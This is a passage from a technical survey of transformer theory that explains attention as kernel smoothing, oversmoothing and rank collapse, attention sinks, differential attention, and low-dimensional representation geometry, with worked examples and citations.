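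The data are also unusual. In 1964 the $y_i$ were noisy measurements of the quantity to be estimated, whereas a transformer computes its own keys and values, and training can change both. The tokens of a text are far from independent, and there is usually no true function for a head's output to approximate. Results about bias and variance are therefore a guide to what a head could do, but they don't guarantee what a trained head does. The analogy is closest in recall tasks like the "Hakuna" example, where earlier tokens are actual examples of which token follows which.

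Hsu and Lai proved that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator as closely as desired if a suitable set of input vectors is placed before the query. The layer can therefore approximate any reasonably smooth function. This is a strong result about expressive power, but it relies entirely on the input vectors, which include one for each data point and must change with the function. In a real model, earlier layers would have to produce such vectors from ordinary text, and the theorem does not explain how they learn to.

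The kernel-smoothing account does not cover the feed-forward layer, which holds most of the parameters, because that layer does not average across the context. Memory Mosaics replaces it with a second smoother over a fixed set of learned keys and values. This shows that a model can work without the usual feed-forward layer, but not that this layer acts as a smoother.

### Smoothing over the context and over the training data

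The word "kernel" also appears in a different claim, that a trained network predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples. A kernel machine does this with a weighted sum over the training set. An attention head instead averages over the tokens in its current context, so this smoothing does not by itself explain how a network generalises from its training data.

Shalizi first sketches a language model that would search its training text for contexts similar to the present one and average what came next. Real models can't do this, he notes, because they don't keep the training text and have too few parameters to store it. They must still handle contexts that never occurred in training, and he presumes that the network as a whole performs some complicated, implicit smoothing across contexts. That may be right, but it does not follow from the formula for attention. Theorists have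 used the neural tangent kernel to prove a link between extremely wide networks and kernel machines over training data. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* finds that a simplified form of attention does not reach this kernel regime at realistic sizes, even though it too combines values according to similarity.

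## If attention averages, why do deep transformers not blur their inputs together?

Averaging removes some of the differences between the things averaged. A deep transformer applies attention dozens of times, so if its layers only averaged, all the tokens should end up with nearly the same vector. Researchers call this oversmoothing, a term from research on graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly averages over its neighbours.

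Suppose a text has two tokens, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other a weight of 0.3. Leaving out the value matrix, one layer turns their vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ into

$$x_1' = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2.$$

The mean of the two vectors stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks to 0.4 times its former size. After ten layers, about 0.0001 of the original difference is left.

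A skip connection adds each token's old vector to the average. The mean then doubles at every layer, while the difference grows by a factor of 1.4. Normalisation rescales the vectors before the next layer uses them, so the difference matters only relative to the mean. The ratio of difference to mean is multiplied by 0.7 at each layer, which leaves about 3% of its starting value after ten layers. The skip connection slows the collapse a great deal, but an 80-layer model of this kind would still lose almost all the difference.

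### Rank collapse in pure attention

The weights in this example are fixed. In real attention they depend on the tokens, and this can make the collapse much faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound for networks that consist only of attention layers, with no skip connections or feed-forward layers. Let $r_0$ measure how far the token vectors are from being identical at the start, and $r_L$ the same after $L$ layers. Then

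$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. If $r$ reaches zero, the matrix of token vectors has identical rows and therefore a rank of at most 1, so the phenomenon is also known as rank collapse.

Each layer cubes the bound on the remaining difference and multiplies it by $c$. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. One factor of $r$ comes from the differences that the layer averages. The other two come from the scores, because the part of a score that varies from query to query is a product of two such differences, one from the query's token and one from the key's. Tokens that are already similar therefore have similar attention weights and receive nearly the same average.

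The theorem applies only when the weights are small and the tokens start out fairly similar. With $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 2$, the bound grows with every layer, so it does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues think this condition is too pessimistic, because they saw collapse more widely in experiments. When they removed the skip connections from the trained language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike in all three. But they caution that this gave the feed-forward layers inputs unlike any in their training, and they expect that retraining would slow the collapse.

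Skip connections also make networks easier to train, so a network that fails without them may have failed because it trained poorly. Dong and colleagues built a small test to separate this problem from blurring. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, always giving it the correct current positions, and it learned the task almost perfectly even without a skip connection. Then they repeatedly applied the layer to its own output. With attention alone, the two points drifted together instead of following their arcs. Adding a skip connection or a feed-forward layer stopped or greatly slowed this, and so did making the layer wider. Since training had succeeded, the failure came from what repeated attention computes.

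Dong and colleagues' result about skip connections is much weaker than their theorem about pure attention. They showed that infinitely many parameter settings avoid collapse, but their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention does nothing. Complete transformers can still collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026), for example, describes small language models with 12 and 24 layers that collapsed under a pressure deliberately applied during training.

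Researchers also disagree about normalisation. Dong and colleagues argue that it plays no role, because rescaling can't raise the rank of a matrix. The review *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) says that it can slow collapse, as skip connections can. The review also describes a later theorem that covers causal masks. It shows that pure attention collapses exponentially if every other token can draw on one particular token, directly or through intermediate tokens. In a decoder-only model, the first token always meets this condition.

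### Clusters instead of a single point

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, studied attention with skip connections by treating tokens as moving particles and depth as time. They assumed that every layer has the same matrices, and left out normalisation and the feed-forward layer. Under these assumptions, the tokens, suitably rescaled, tend to form several clusters. If the value matrix is the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, they almost always settle at the corners of a polytope (a many-sided solid) that has far fewer corners than there are tokens. With other value matrices, they settle on other shapes, such as a set of at most three parallel planes.

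With normalisation, theory again predicts a single cluster. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) keeps all vectors at length one and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity. It cites a theorem that, when the vectors have at least three entries, all tokens eventually merge at one point from almost any starting positions, whatever the temperature.

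Tokens can take a very long time to merge into a single cluster. At a low temperature, each token gives nearly all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours, so separate groups hardly attract each other. In simulations, the tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged much more slowly. A real model has a limited number of layers, so it may stop before the clusters merge. In ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in all 24 of its layers, the tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph grew more alike with depth, and running the layer 48 times made them more alike still. This test used only one paragraph, and few models share parameters across layers.

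Some clustering may be useful, since predicting the next token means narrowing many possibilities to a few. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) presents smoothing as an improvement.

Under a causal mask, tokens can stay apart forever, even in such an idealised model. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, gives an example with two tokens in a plane and a value matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token attends only to itself, and settles at $(1, 0)$. Suppose the second token is at $(-0.8,\, 0.6)$, and gives a weight of 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself. Its attention output is

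$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8,\,0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4,\,1.8) = (-1.6,\,1.2),$$

which is exactly twice its own vector. Normalisation removes the factor of two, so the token stays where it is. With the query and key matrices that Yi chose, it also returns there after a small push, and about 38 per cent of random starting positions led to an arrangement of this kind. The example disproved a conjecture that later tokens would almost always join the first token or end up directly opposite it. The escape depends on the value matrix stretching one direction more than all others. With the identity matrix, the tokens merge again.

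### Value matrices that amplify differences

A value matrix can reverse the blurring in the two-token example. Suppose the matrix multiplies every vector by a number $h$. With the skip connection, each layer then multiplies the mean by $1 + h$ and the difference by $1 + 0.4h$. If $h = 1$, these factors are 2 and 1.4, as before. If $h = -0.5$, they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference grows relative to the mean by a factor of 1.6 per layer, or about 110 over ten layers. A head with negative $h$ subtracts a multiple of the average from each token, which sharpens the contrast between them.

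Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, extended this reasoning to any number of tokens. Their result uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. If $\lambda_A$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of attention weights and $\lambda_H$ one of the product of the value and output matrices, the corresponding part of the token vectors grows by

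$$1 + \lambda_H \lambda_A$$

at each layer. The part with the largest factor in absolute size eventually dominates. The largest $\lambda_A$ is always 1, and it belongs to the part that all tokens share. If every $\lambda_H$ is positive, the shared part wins and the tokens converge. If every $\lambda_H$ lies between −1 and 0, the differences win. Even then, the tokens may become multiples of one vector, so that they differ in only one direction and the rank still collapses.

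These results assume fixed attention weights, identical layers, and no normalisation or feed-forward layers, but Dovonon and colleagues also measured complete trained models. In four image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the representations became smoother with depth. They became less smooth in a small model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images, and alternated between the two in a small BERT model.

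They then trained models with $\lambda_H$ forced to be negative or positive. In the CIFAR-100 model, negative values reduced smoothing on all three measures and positive values increased it. In the ImageNet model, the change had little effect on two of the measures, and in the text model the effects were mixed. Part of the reason may be that normalisation has learned scales, and negative scales can reverse a layer's effect. The value matrices can therefore prevent oversmoothing, but they do not control it alone.

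### Attention sinks

A head can also limit blurring by adding almost nothing to a token's representation. Its attention weights must add up to one, so it does this by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token, which attracts a lot of attention despite carrying little information, is called an attention sink. In most language models it is the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short keys and values. It still gets high scores because its key has nearly the same direction as the queries.

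In kernel smoothing terms, a sink is an extra data point with a value near zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose a sink takes 0.9 of the weight in the two-token example, leaving 0.07 and 0.03 for the two tokens. With the skip connection, the relative difference shrinks by a factor of only $1.04/1.1 \approx 0.95$ per layer. After ten layers, 57 per cent of it is left, compared with 3 per cent without the sink.

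Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks for this purpose. They changed one word of a prompt to Google's Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also describe a head in the first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

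If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models, which have more layers and heads to mix the tokens. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their weight on average:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
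| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

Longer contexts should also produce more sinks, because each average takes in more tokens. They tested this by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones.

Both results agree with the theory, although it predicted only the direction of the effects. The evidence that sinks are necessary is weaker. In another set of small models, the share of heads with a sink (here at least 30 per cent of the weight) ranged from 28 to 91 per cent, depending on how the training text was arranged and marked, while the loss on new text stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. Removing the start marker from a model always trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but that input was also unlike its training text.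 Models trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as a sink and performed just as well. Some newer designs remove sinks by adding gates, which give a head another way to reduce its output.

### Subtracting one average from another

A kernel smoother can't give any data point a negative weight. *Differential Transformer* (2024) removes this restriction by computing two sets of attention weights in each head and subtracting one from the other:

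$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right)V.$$

Training determines $\lambda$. The idea comes from noise-cancelling headphones: if both sets give similar small weights to irrelevant tokens, subtraction removes most of that weight. Subtraction can also reverse the blurring. Suppose each of the two tokens has weights of 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for the other in the first set, and 0.3 for itself and 0.7 for the other in the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined weights are 0.55 for itself and −0.05 for the other. One layer then multiplies the tokens' mean by 0.5 and their difference by 0.6, so the difference relative to the mean grows by 20 per cent, even without a skip connection.

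In language modelling, according to curves fitted to the results, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matched an ordinary transformer with 11 billion. A differential model with 3 billion parameters needed 160 billion training tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 251 billion. In a test of retrieving two facts from a text containing six similar ones, the differential model was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model. When the answer was at the end of the text, the differential model placed 0.40 of its attention on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for the ordinary model.

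Later work supports the benefit of differential attention and tries to make it more efficient. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) compared its own method with several alternatives to softmax attention, and found differential attention the strongest of those alternatives. But *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that differential attention uses considerably more computation and memory than ordinary attention with the same number of parameters. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) therefore uses fewer heads for the subtracted weights and shares them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, instead add query heads, which lets their second version generate text as fast as an ordinary transformer. Their code, in Hugging Face's *Differential Transformer V2*, computes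 a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for every token and head, so the amount subtracted can vary.

The reason subtraction helps is less certain. *Differential Transformer* cites a proof that subtraction counteracts rank collapse, but the gains above are in prediction and retrieval, and don't show whether tokens stayed further apart. *NDT* (2026) rejects the idea that subtraction cancels noise and proposes that the two sets of weights specialise in different aspects of the text, which would make adding them useful too.

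Ordinary transformers can also subtract one average from another, because a layer adds its heads' outputs and the product of one head's value and output matrices can have the opposite sign to another's. This requires a second set of value and output parameters. The success of differential attention therefore suggests that it is useful to have a form of subtraction that needs fewer parameters or is easier to learn, not that ordinary layers can't subtract.

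Kernel smoothing still accurately describes how a single softmax head averages its values. But the layer can add that average to a token, subtract it or nearly ignore it. A deep stack keeps its tokens distinct only because training finds a workable mixture of the three, so an explanation of why transformers work has to cover that mixture as well as the averaging.

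## Do transformer layers work in low-dimensional spaces?

A smoother over keys that vary in all 64 of their dimensions would need an impossibly long context, so attention can smooth well only if the keys really vary in far fewer. The geometric account holds that they do, and that the same is true of the other vectors in the network. Researchers use "low-dimensional" for at least four different claims:

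- Each attention head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream.
- The token vectors inside a model lie close to surfaces with few dimensions.
- Some of these surfaces are curved, and layers compute by rotating and combining them.
- Adapting a trained model to a new task requires changing its parameters in only a few directions.

These claims need separate evidence. A head has a low rank because of the shape of its matrices, whatever the text. A model might need only small changes to its parameters even if its token vectors filled the whole space.

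"Dimension" also has two meanings here. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the angle, locates a point on it, and a linear dimension of 2, because it takes a plane to contain it. A coiled spring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 3. Both are manifolds, which may curve but look flat up close and have the same intrinsic dimension everywhere.

### Low-rank heads and latent attention

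The low rank of a head saves many parameters in a large model. If token vectors have 4,096 numbers and heads use 128, the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ has 16.8 million entries but a rank of at most 128, and the two matrices together have only about 1.05 million parameters. A token's vector can therefore change in 3,968 independent directions without altering its query in that head.

A whole layer has no such limit, because 32 heads of 128 numbers can together read all 4,096 directions. Designers also choose the head size, so the low rank alone is not evidence about language. Better evidence is that the restriction does so little harm. In the translation experiments of Vaswani and colleagues, eight small heads did better than one large head.

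Trained heads may rely on even fewer directions. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) averages the vectors at each position over many texts to isolate what the model encodes about position. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, these averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, with an estimated rank of about 9 to 13. In many GPT-2 heads, the largest off-diagonal entries of the query–key product act on roughly 20 directions that carry position.

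Smoothness explains the low dimension here. Song and Zhong proved that if the similarity between positions changes smoothly, a few slowly varying waves can closely approximate it. Neighbouring positions usually play similar roles in a text, so a model might plausibly learn this smoothness.

DeepSeek's latent attention makes a stronger assumption than ordinary heads do. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of 128 numbers, so storing everything would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Instead, each layer compresses the token's vector $x$ to a shared vector of 512 numbers, and every head reconstructs its own keys and values from that:

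$$c = xW_{\text{down}}, \qquad k_h = cW_{K,h}, \qquad v_h = cW_{V,h}.$$

Rotary position embedding does not combine well with this compression, so the layer also stores a 64-number position key that all heads share. In total, it stores 576 numbers, a 57th of the full amount.

Latent attention forces the content of all 128 heads through the same 512 directions, whereas ordinary attention restricts each head separately. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 and reported slightly better results than with ordinary attention. Keys and values evidently do not need thousands of independent directions, although 512 is far above most estimates of intrinsic dimension.

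### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The standard methods infer the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. The two-nearest-neighbour method works as follows:

1. Collect one vector from each of several thousand texts, for example the vector of the last token after a given layer.
2. For each vector, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest.
3. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$.
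4. Estimate the dimension as the number of vectors divided by the sum of $\ln \mu$ over all of them.

The method relies on the fact that a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^d$. If points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. The chance that it lies within a fraction $1/s$ of the radius is therefore $s^{-d}$, so

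$$P(\mu > s) = s^{-d},$$

and the average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/d$. An average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. In two dimensions, the median ratio is 1.41, while in 20 dimensions it is only 1.035.

With ratios this close to 1, a little noise can distort the estimate. Noise also spreads points in every direction, so at very short distances even a curve looks high-dimensional. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents an extension called Gride, which uses more distant neighbours and is more stable on noisy data. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares the 20th neighbour with the 40th.

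Using distant neighbours changes what the method measures. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies Gride at six scales, from 16 to 512 neighbours, because small neighbourhoods show the local shape and large ones show how that shape relates to distant regions. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) instead looks for a range of scales where the estimate is stable.

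Neighbours are also far apart in high-dimensional spaces. If 10,000 points are evenly spread through a 20-dimensional cube, a typical point's nearest neighbour is at least about three-quarters of the cube's side away. The methods assume that the surface is flat and the points are evenly spread over that distance, so an estimate of 20 dimensions is best read as a rough description of how crowded the points are.

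### Intrinsic dimension across layers

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension first rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers. In 2023 Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall in large transformers trained on proteins and images.

Language models show a similar pattern. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and was 1 to 3 per cent of the vectors' width. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) estimates the dimension for three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The estimates were similar in all three models and rose mostly in the early layers.

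Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for reasoning in law, science, programming and mathematics, though the detailed results range from 15 to 25. The study used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose vectors have 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Anderson calls the estimates dimensions of reasoning trajectories, but took them from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The estimates therefore describe how much the starting points of the reasoning vary, which also depends on how varied the questions are.

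The linear dimension in the same experiment was much higher, with 92 to 501 directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance, as expected for a strongly curved surface. Comparisons between subjects are less reliable. Programming had the lowest linear dimension, but its data set contained only 164 problems, and 164 points can't span more than 163 directions around their mean. Three of the eight results are exactly 501, which suggests the calculation had an upper limit.

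In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked Ministral 3 8B as it reasoned through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. The intrinsic and linear dimensions both stayed at about 10 throughout. When the model was working out one part of an expression, its vectors for "true" and "false" became easy to separate with a flat boundary. The separation then faded, and partly returned when the model needed the result again. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model saves space by keeping only the currently relevant results easy to read. However, the dimensions were low partly because the test used 256 problems in an identical format and compared them at matching steps.

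### Are these surfaces really manifolds?

A dimension estimator returns a number for any set of points, even one that is not a manifold. A line attached to a sheet, for example, is one-dimensional in some places and two-dimensional in others, and the estimator may return a value in between.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) directly tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. For each token in the vocabulary, they counted how many other embeddings lay within a distance $r$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the count should grow as $r^d$, so plotting the log of the count against $\log r$ should give a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change in slope means the space around the token is either irregular or very strongly curved.

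They also tested a looser model, in which the slope can fall with distance but not rise. A long ribbon fits this model because it looks two-dimensional up close and like a line from further away.

GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B all failed the manifold test at some tokens, and all but Pythia also failed the looser test. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the beginning of a word. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their irregular tokens differed considerably, so the irregularities depend on training as well as vocabulary.

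Mabrok replies that these are input embeddings, and that the layers then organise the vectors into a smooth manifold as they take in context. He bases this on his low estimates of intrinsic dimension and on curvature measurements consistent with a smooth surface. The low estimates don't establish smoothness, because a set with corners and junctions can also have a low dimension. His reply would be stronger if he applied the test of Robinson and colleagues to the vectors in later layers.

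Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't permanently remove the irregularities. They prove that if the set of token embeddings is not a manifold, then the set of sequences of these embeddings can't be a manifold at every length. This result applies to sequences of separate embeddings, but a layer mixes the embeddings into new vectors. A second theorem gives conditions under which irregularities reach the output of a typical transformer, but it doesn't rule out an exception produced by training. The evidence is therefore stronger for low dimension in later layers than for a single smooth manifold.

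### Counting characters on a curve

A model may represent a particular quantity on a smooth curve, whatever the overall shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task is to continue text wrapped at a fixed width, as in old emails or printed code. The model has to predict a line break when the next word no longer fits, but its input is a series of token numbers that don't include each token's length.

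In the main example, each line can hold 50 characters. The last line is 42 characters long and ends with "also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would make the line 51 characters long, so the model predicts a line break. When the sentence describes tin instead, the next word fits and the model writes it.

The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several heads in the first layer attend to that line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens, so each head roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. Its output corresponds to that number times the average token length of about four characters, corrected for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97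 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the token vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the averages, and within those directions the averages form a twisted curve similar to a helix. The vectors added by a single first-layer head lie nearly on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together.

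The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. It does this with heads whose query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. A simplified version in two dimensions shows how this works. Put count $i$ on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees and line width $k$ at $2k$ degrees, and let the head turn the counts by a further 10 degrees. Their dot product is then

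$$\cos\big(2(i + 5 - k)^{\circ}\big),$$

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the width is 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.64 at a count of 20. Had the model stored both numbers as lengths along a single line, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

Measurements in the real model match this picture. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and are most similar when the two numbers are equal. Multiplying by the head's matrices raises the similarity to nearly 1, and it is then highest when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

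One head's output isn't enough to distinguish all distances. For example, the first head studied gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses several heads with different rotations, and the sum of their outputs is a different vector for each distance.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91 per cent of the time.

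Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the model's six directions for the count. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Substituting a different count, within those six directions only, changed whether the model broke the line.

They also predicted a way to make it fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

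This is strong evidence that a large model computes with a curved, low-dimensional surface for one task it does well. Even for that task, the explanation does not cover how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. For steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues found no geometric description and relied on lists of separate features.

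### Where curved manifolds come from

In the simplified example, neighbouring counts are only 0.035 apart on a circle of radius 1, which makes them easy to confuse. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would solve this but require 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a plain circle would, and needs only those six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues obtained similar ripples in a simulation of points on a six-dimensional sphere that attracted their close neighbours and repelled all others.

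Curvature also makes more information available to the next layer, which begins by multiplying its input by matrices. If a model stores a quantity $z$ along a nearly straight arc, a matrix can recover $z$ but not $z^2$. If the curve also varies with $z^2$ and $z^3$ in other directions, a matrix can recover those too. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives this as a reason for a model to use more dimensions than a concept seems to need.

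They also explain what distance along such a curve means. Suppose that each value of a concept, such as a date, has its own vector of length one, and that the cosine similarity of two vectors is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance $\delta^2$ between the values, at least when the values are close. Then

$$|v - v'|^2 = 2 - 2\,g(\delta^2) \approx -2\,g'(0)\,\delta^2.$$

Every short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the step between the values, and adding up the steps gives the same ratio for long paths. Distance along the curve is thus proportional to distance in the concept, though the straight-line distance between vectors may not be. The curve also has the same basic form as the concept, so dates of the year should lie on a loop and years of a century on an open curve.

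In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances between them did not at first match the differences in time, because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then measured time on a logarithmic scale running back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation was 0.99. They adopted this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. In text embeddings from OpenAI, dates formed a loop with roughly correct distances, and colours did so less clearly.

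The theory assumes that similarity reflects distance, and does not show why training would produce this. Whether models use such curves is a separate question. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B. He fitted a curve to the model's vectors for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Moving a vector along this curve changed the release year the model gave.

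### Error rates that depend on the dimension

Low dimension should make learning easier, and theory can say by how much. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, studied prompts that contain $n$ examples of an unknown function and ask for its value at a new point. The points have $D$ coordinates but lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold. If the function changes at most in proportion to distance, the squared error of a suitably trained transformer is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

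$$\frac{n D^3}{\sqrt{\Gamma}} + n^{-2/(2+d)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the number of different functions seen in training. The proof constructs a transformer that carries out kernel regression exactly.

The second term depends on the intrinsic dimension $d$ rather than $D$. Halving it takes 4 times as many examples in the prompt if $d = 2$, about 2,000 times as many if $d = 20$, and 8.6 billion times as many if $d = 64$. A dimension of 20 is much better than 64, but still far too high for smoothing alone to learn a complicated function from one prompt. The first term still depends on $D$. The number of training functions needed to make it small enough grows with $D^6$, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ when $D$ is 4,096, though a bound of this kind may greatly exaggerate what training needs.

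In small transformers trained on functions over a sphere, the last layer's attention scores resembled a Gaussian kernel. The correlation averaged 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt and 0.67 with 32, though high correlations are easier to get with only four points.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, apply similar reasoning to training. Scaling laws are the observation that a model's error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data and of the number of parameters. For the same kind of function, their theory gives

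$$\text{error} \sim n^{-2/(2+d)} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{error} \sim N^{-2/d},$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples and $N$ the number of parameters.

To test the first formula, they trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple children's stories, and estimated $d$ from the vectors in the last layer. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02. The theory also correctly predicted that the error would fall fastest on the children's stories. Its predictions for the number of parameters were less accurate.

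Few theories of transformers predict a number, so this is a notable success. But the test is not very sensitive, because at a dimension of 15, a tolerance of 0.02 in the exponent covers dimensions from about 12.5 to 18.5. The result also depends on how one measures the loss. Havrilla and Liao quote data exponents of 0.095 for GPT-2 and 0.28 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which by their formula would mean dimensions of 19 and 5. The training text is unlikely to differ that much. One reason for the gap is that the Chinchilla analysis first subtracts an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, while Havrilla and Liao fit the whole loss.

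### Deriving attention from compression

If token vectors should lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces, one can try to derive a layer that moves them there. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues did this in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They start from a quantity called the coding rate, which is roughly the amount of information needed to record a set of vectors to a precision $\epsilon$. For $n$ token vectors, stacked as the rows of $X$, and subspaces with $p$ dimensions and bases $U_1, \dots, U_K$, the total is

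$$R_c(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{p}{n\epsilon^2}\,(XU_k)(XU_k)^{\top}\Big).$$

The goal is to make this rate low, so that the vectors are compact within the subspaces. The rate of the whole set should stay high, so that the vectors do not all collapse together. A third term in the objective favours vectors with many zeros.

One step of gradient descent on $R_c$ involves the inverse of a matrix. After replacing the inverse with a simpler approximation and adding a softmax, they get

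$$X \leftarrow (1-c)\,X + c\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{softmax}\big(XU_k(XU_k)^{\top}\big)\,XU_k\,U_k^{\top},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the step size. This is multi-head attention with a skip connection, except that each head uses one matrix for its queries, keys and values. The feed-forward layer becomes a step of an algorithm for finding vectors with many zeros. In this account, the number of heads is the number of subspaces, and depth is the number of optimisation steps.

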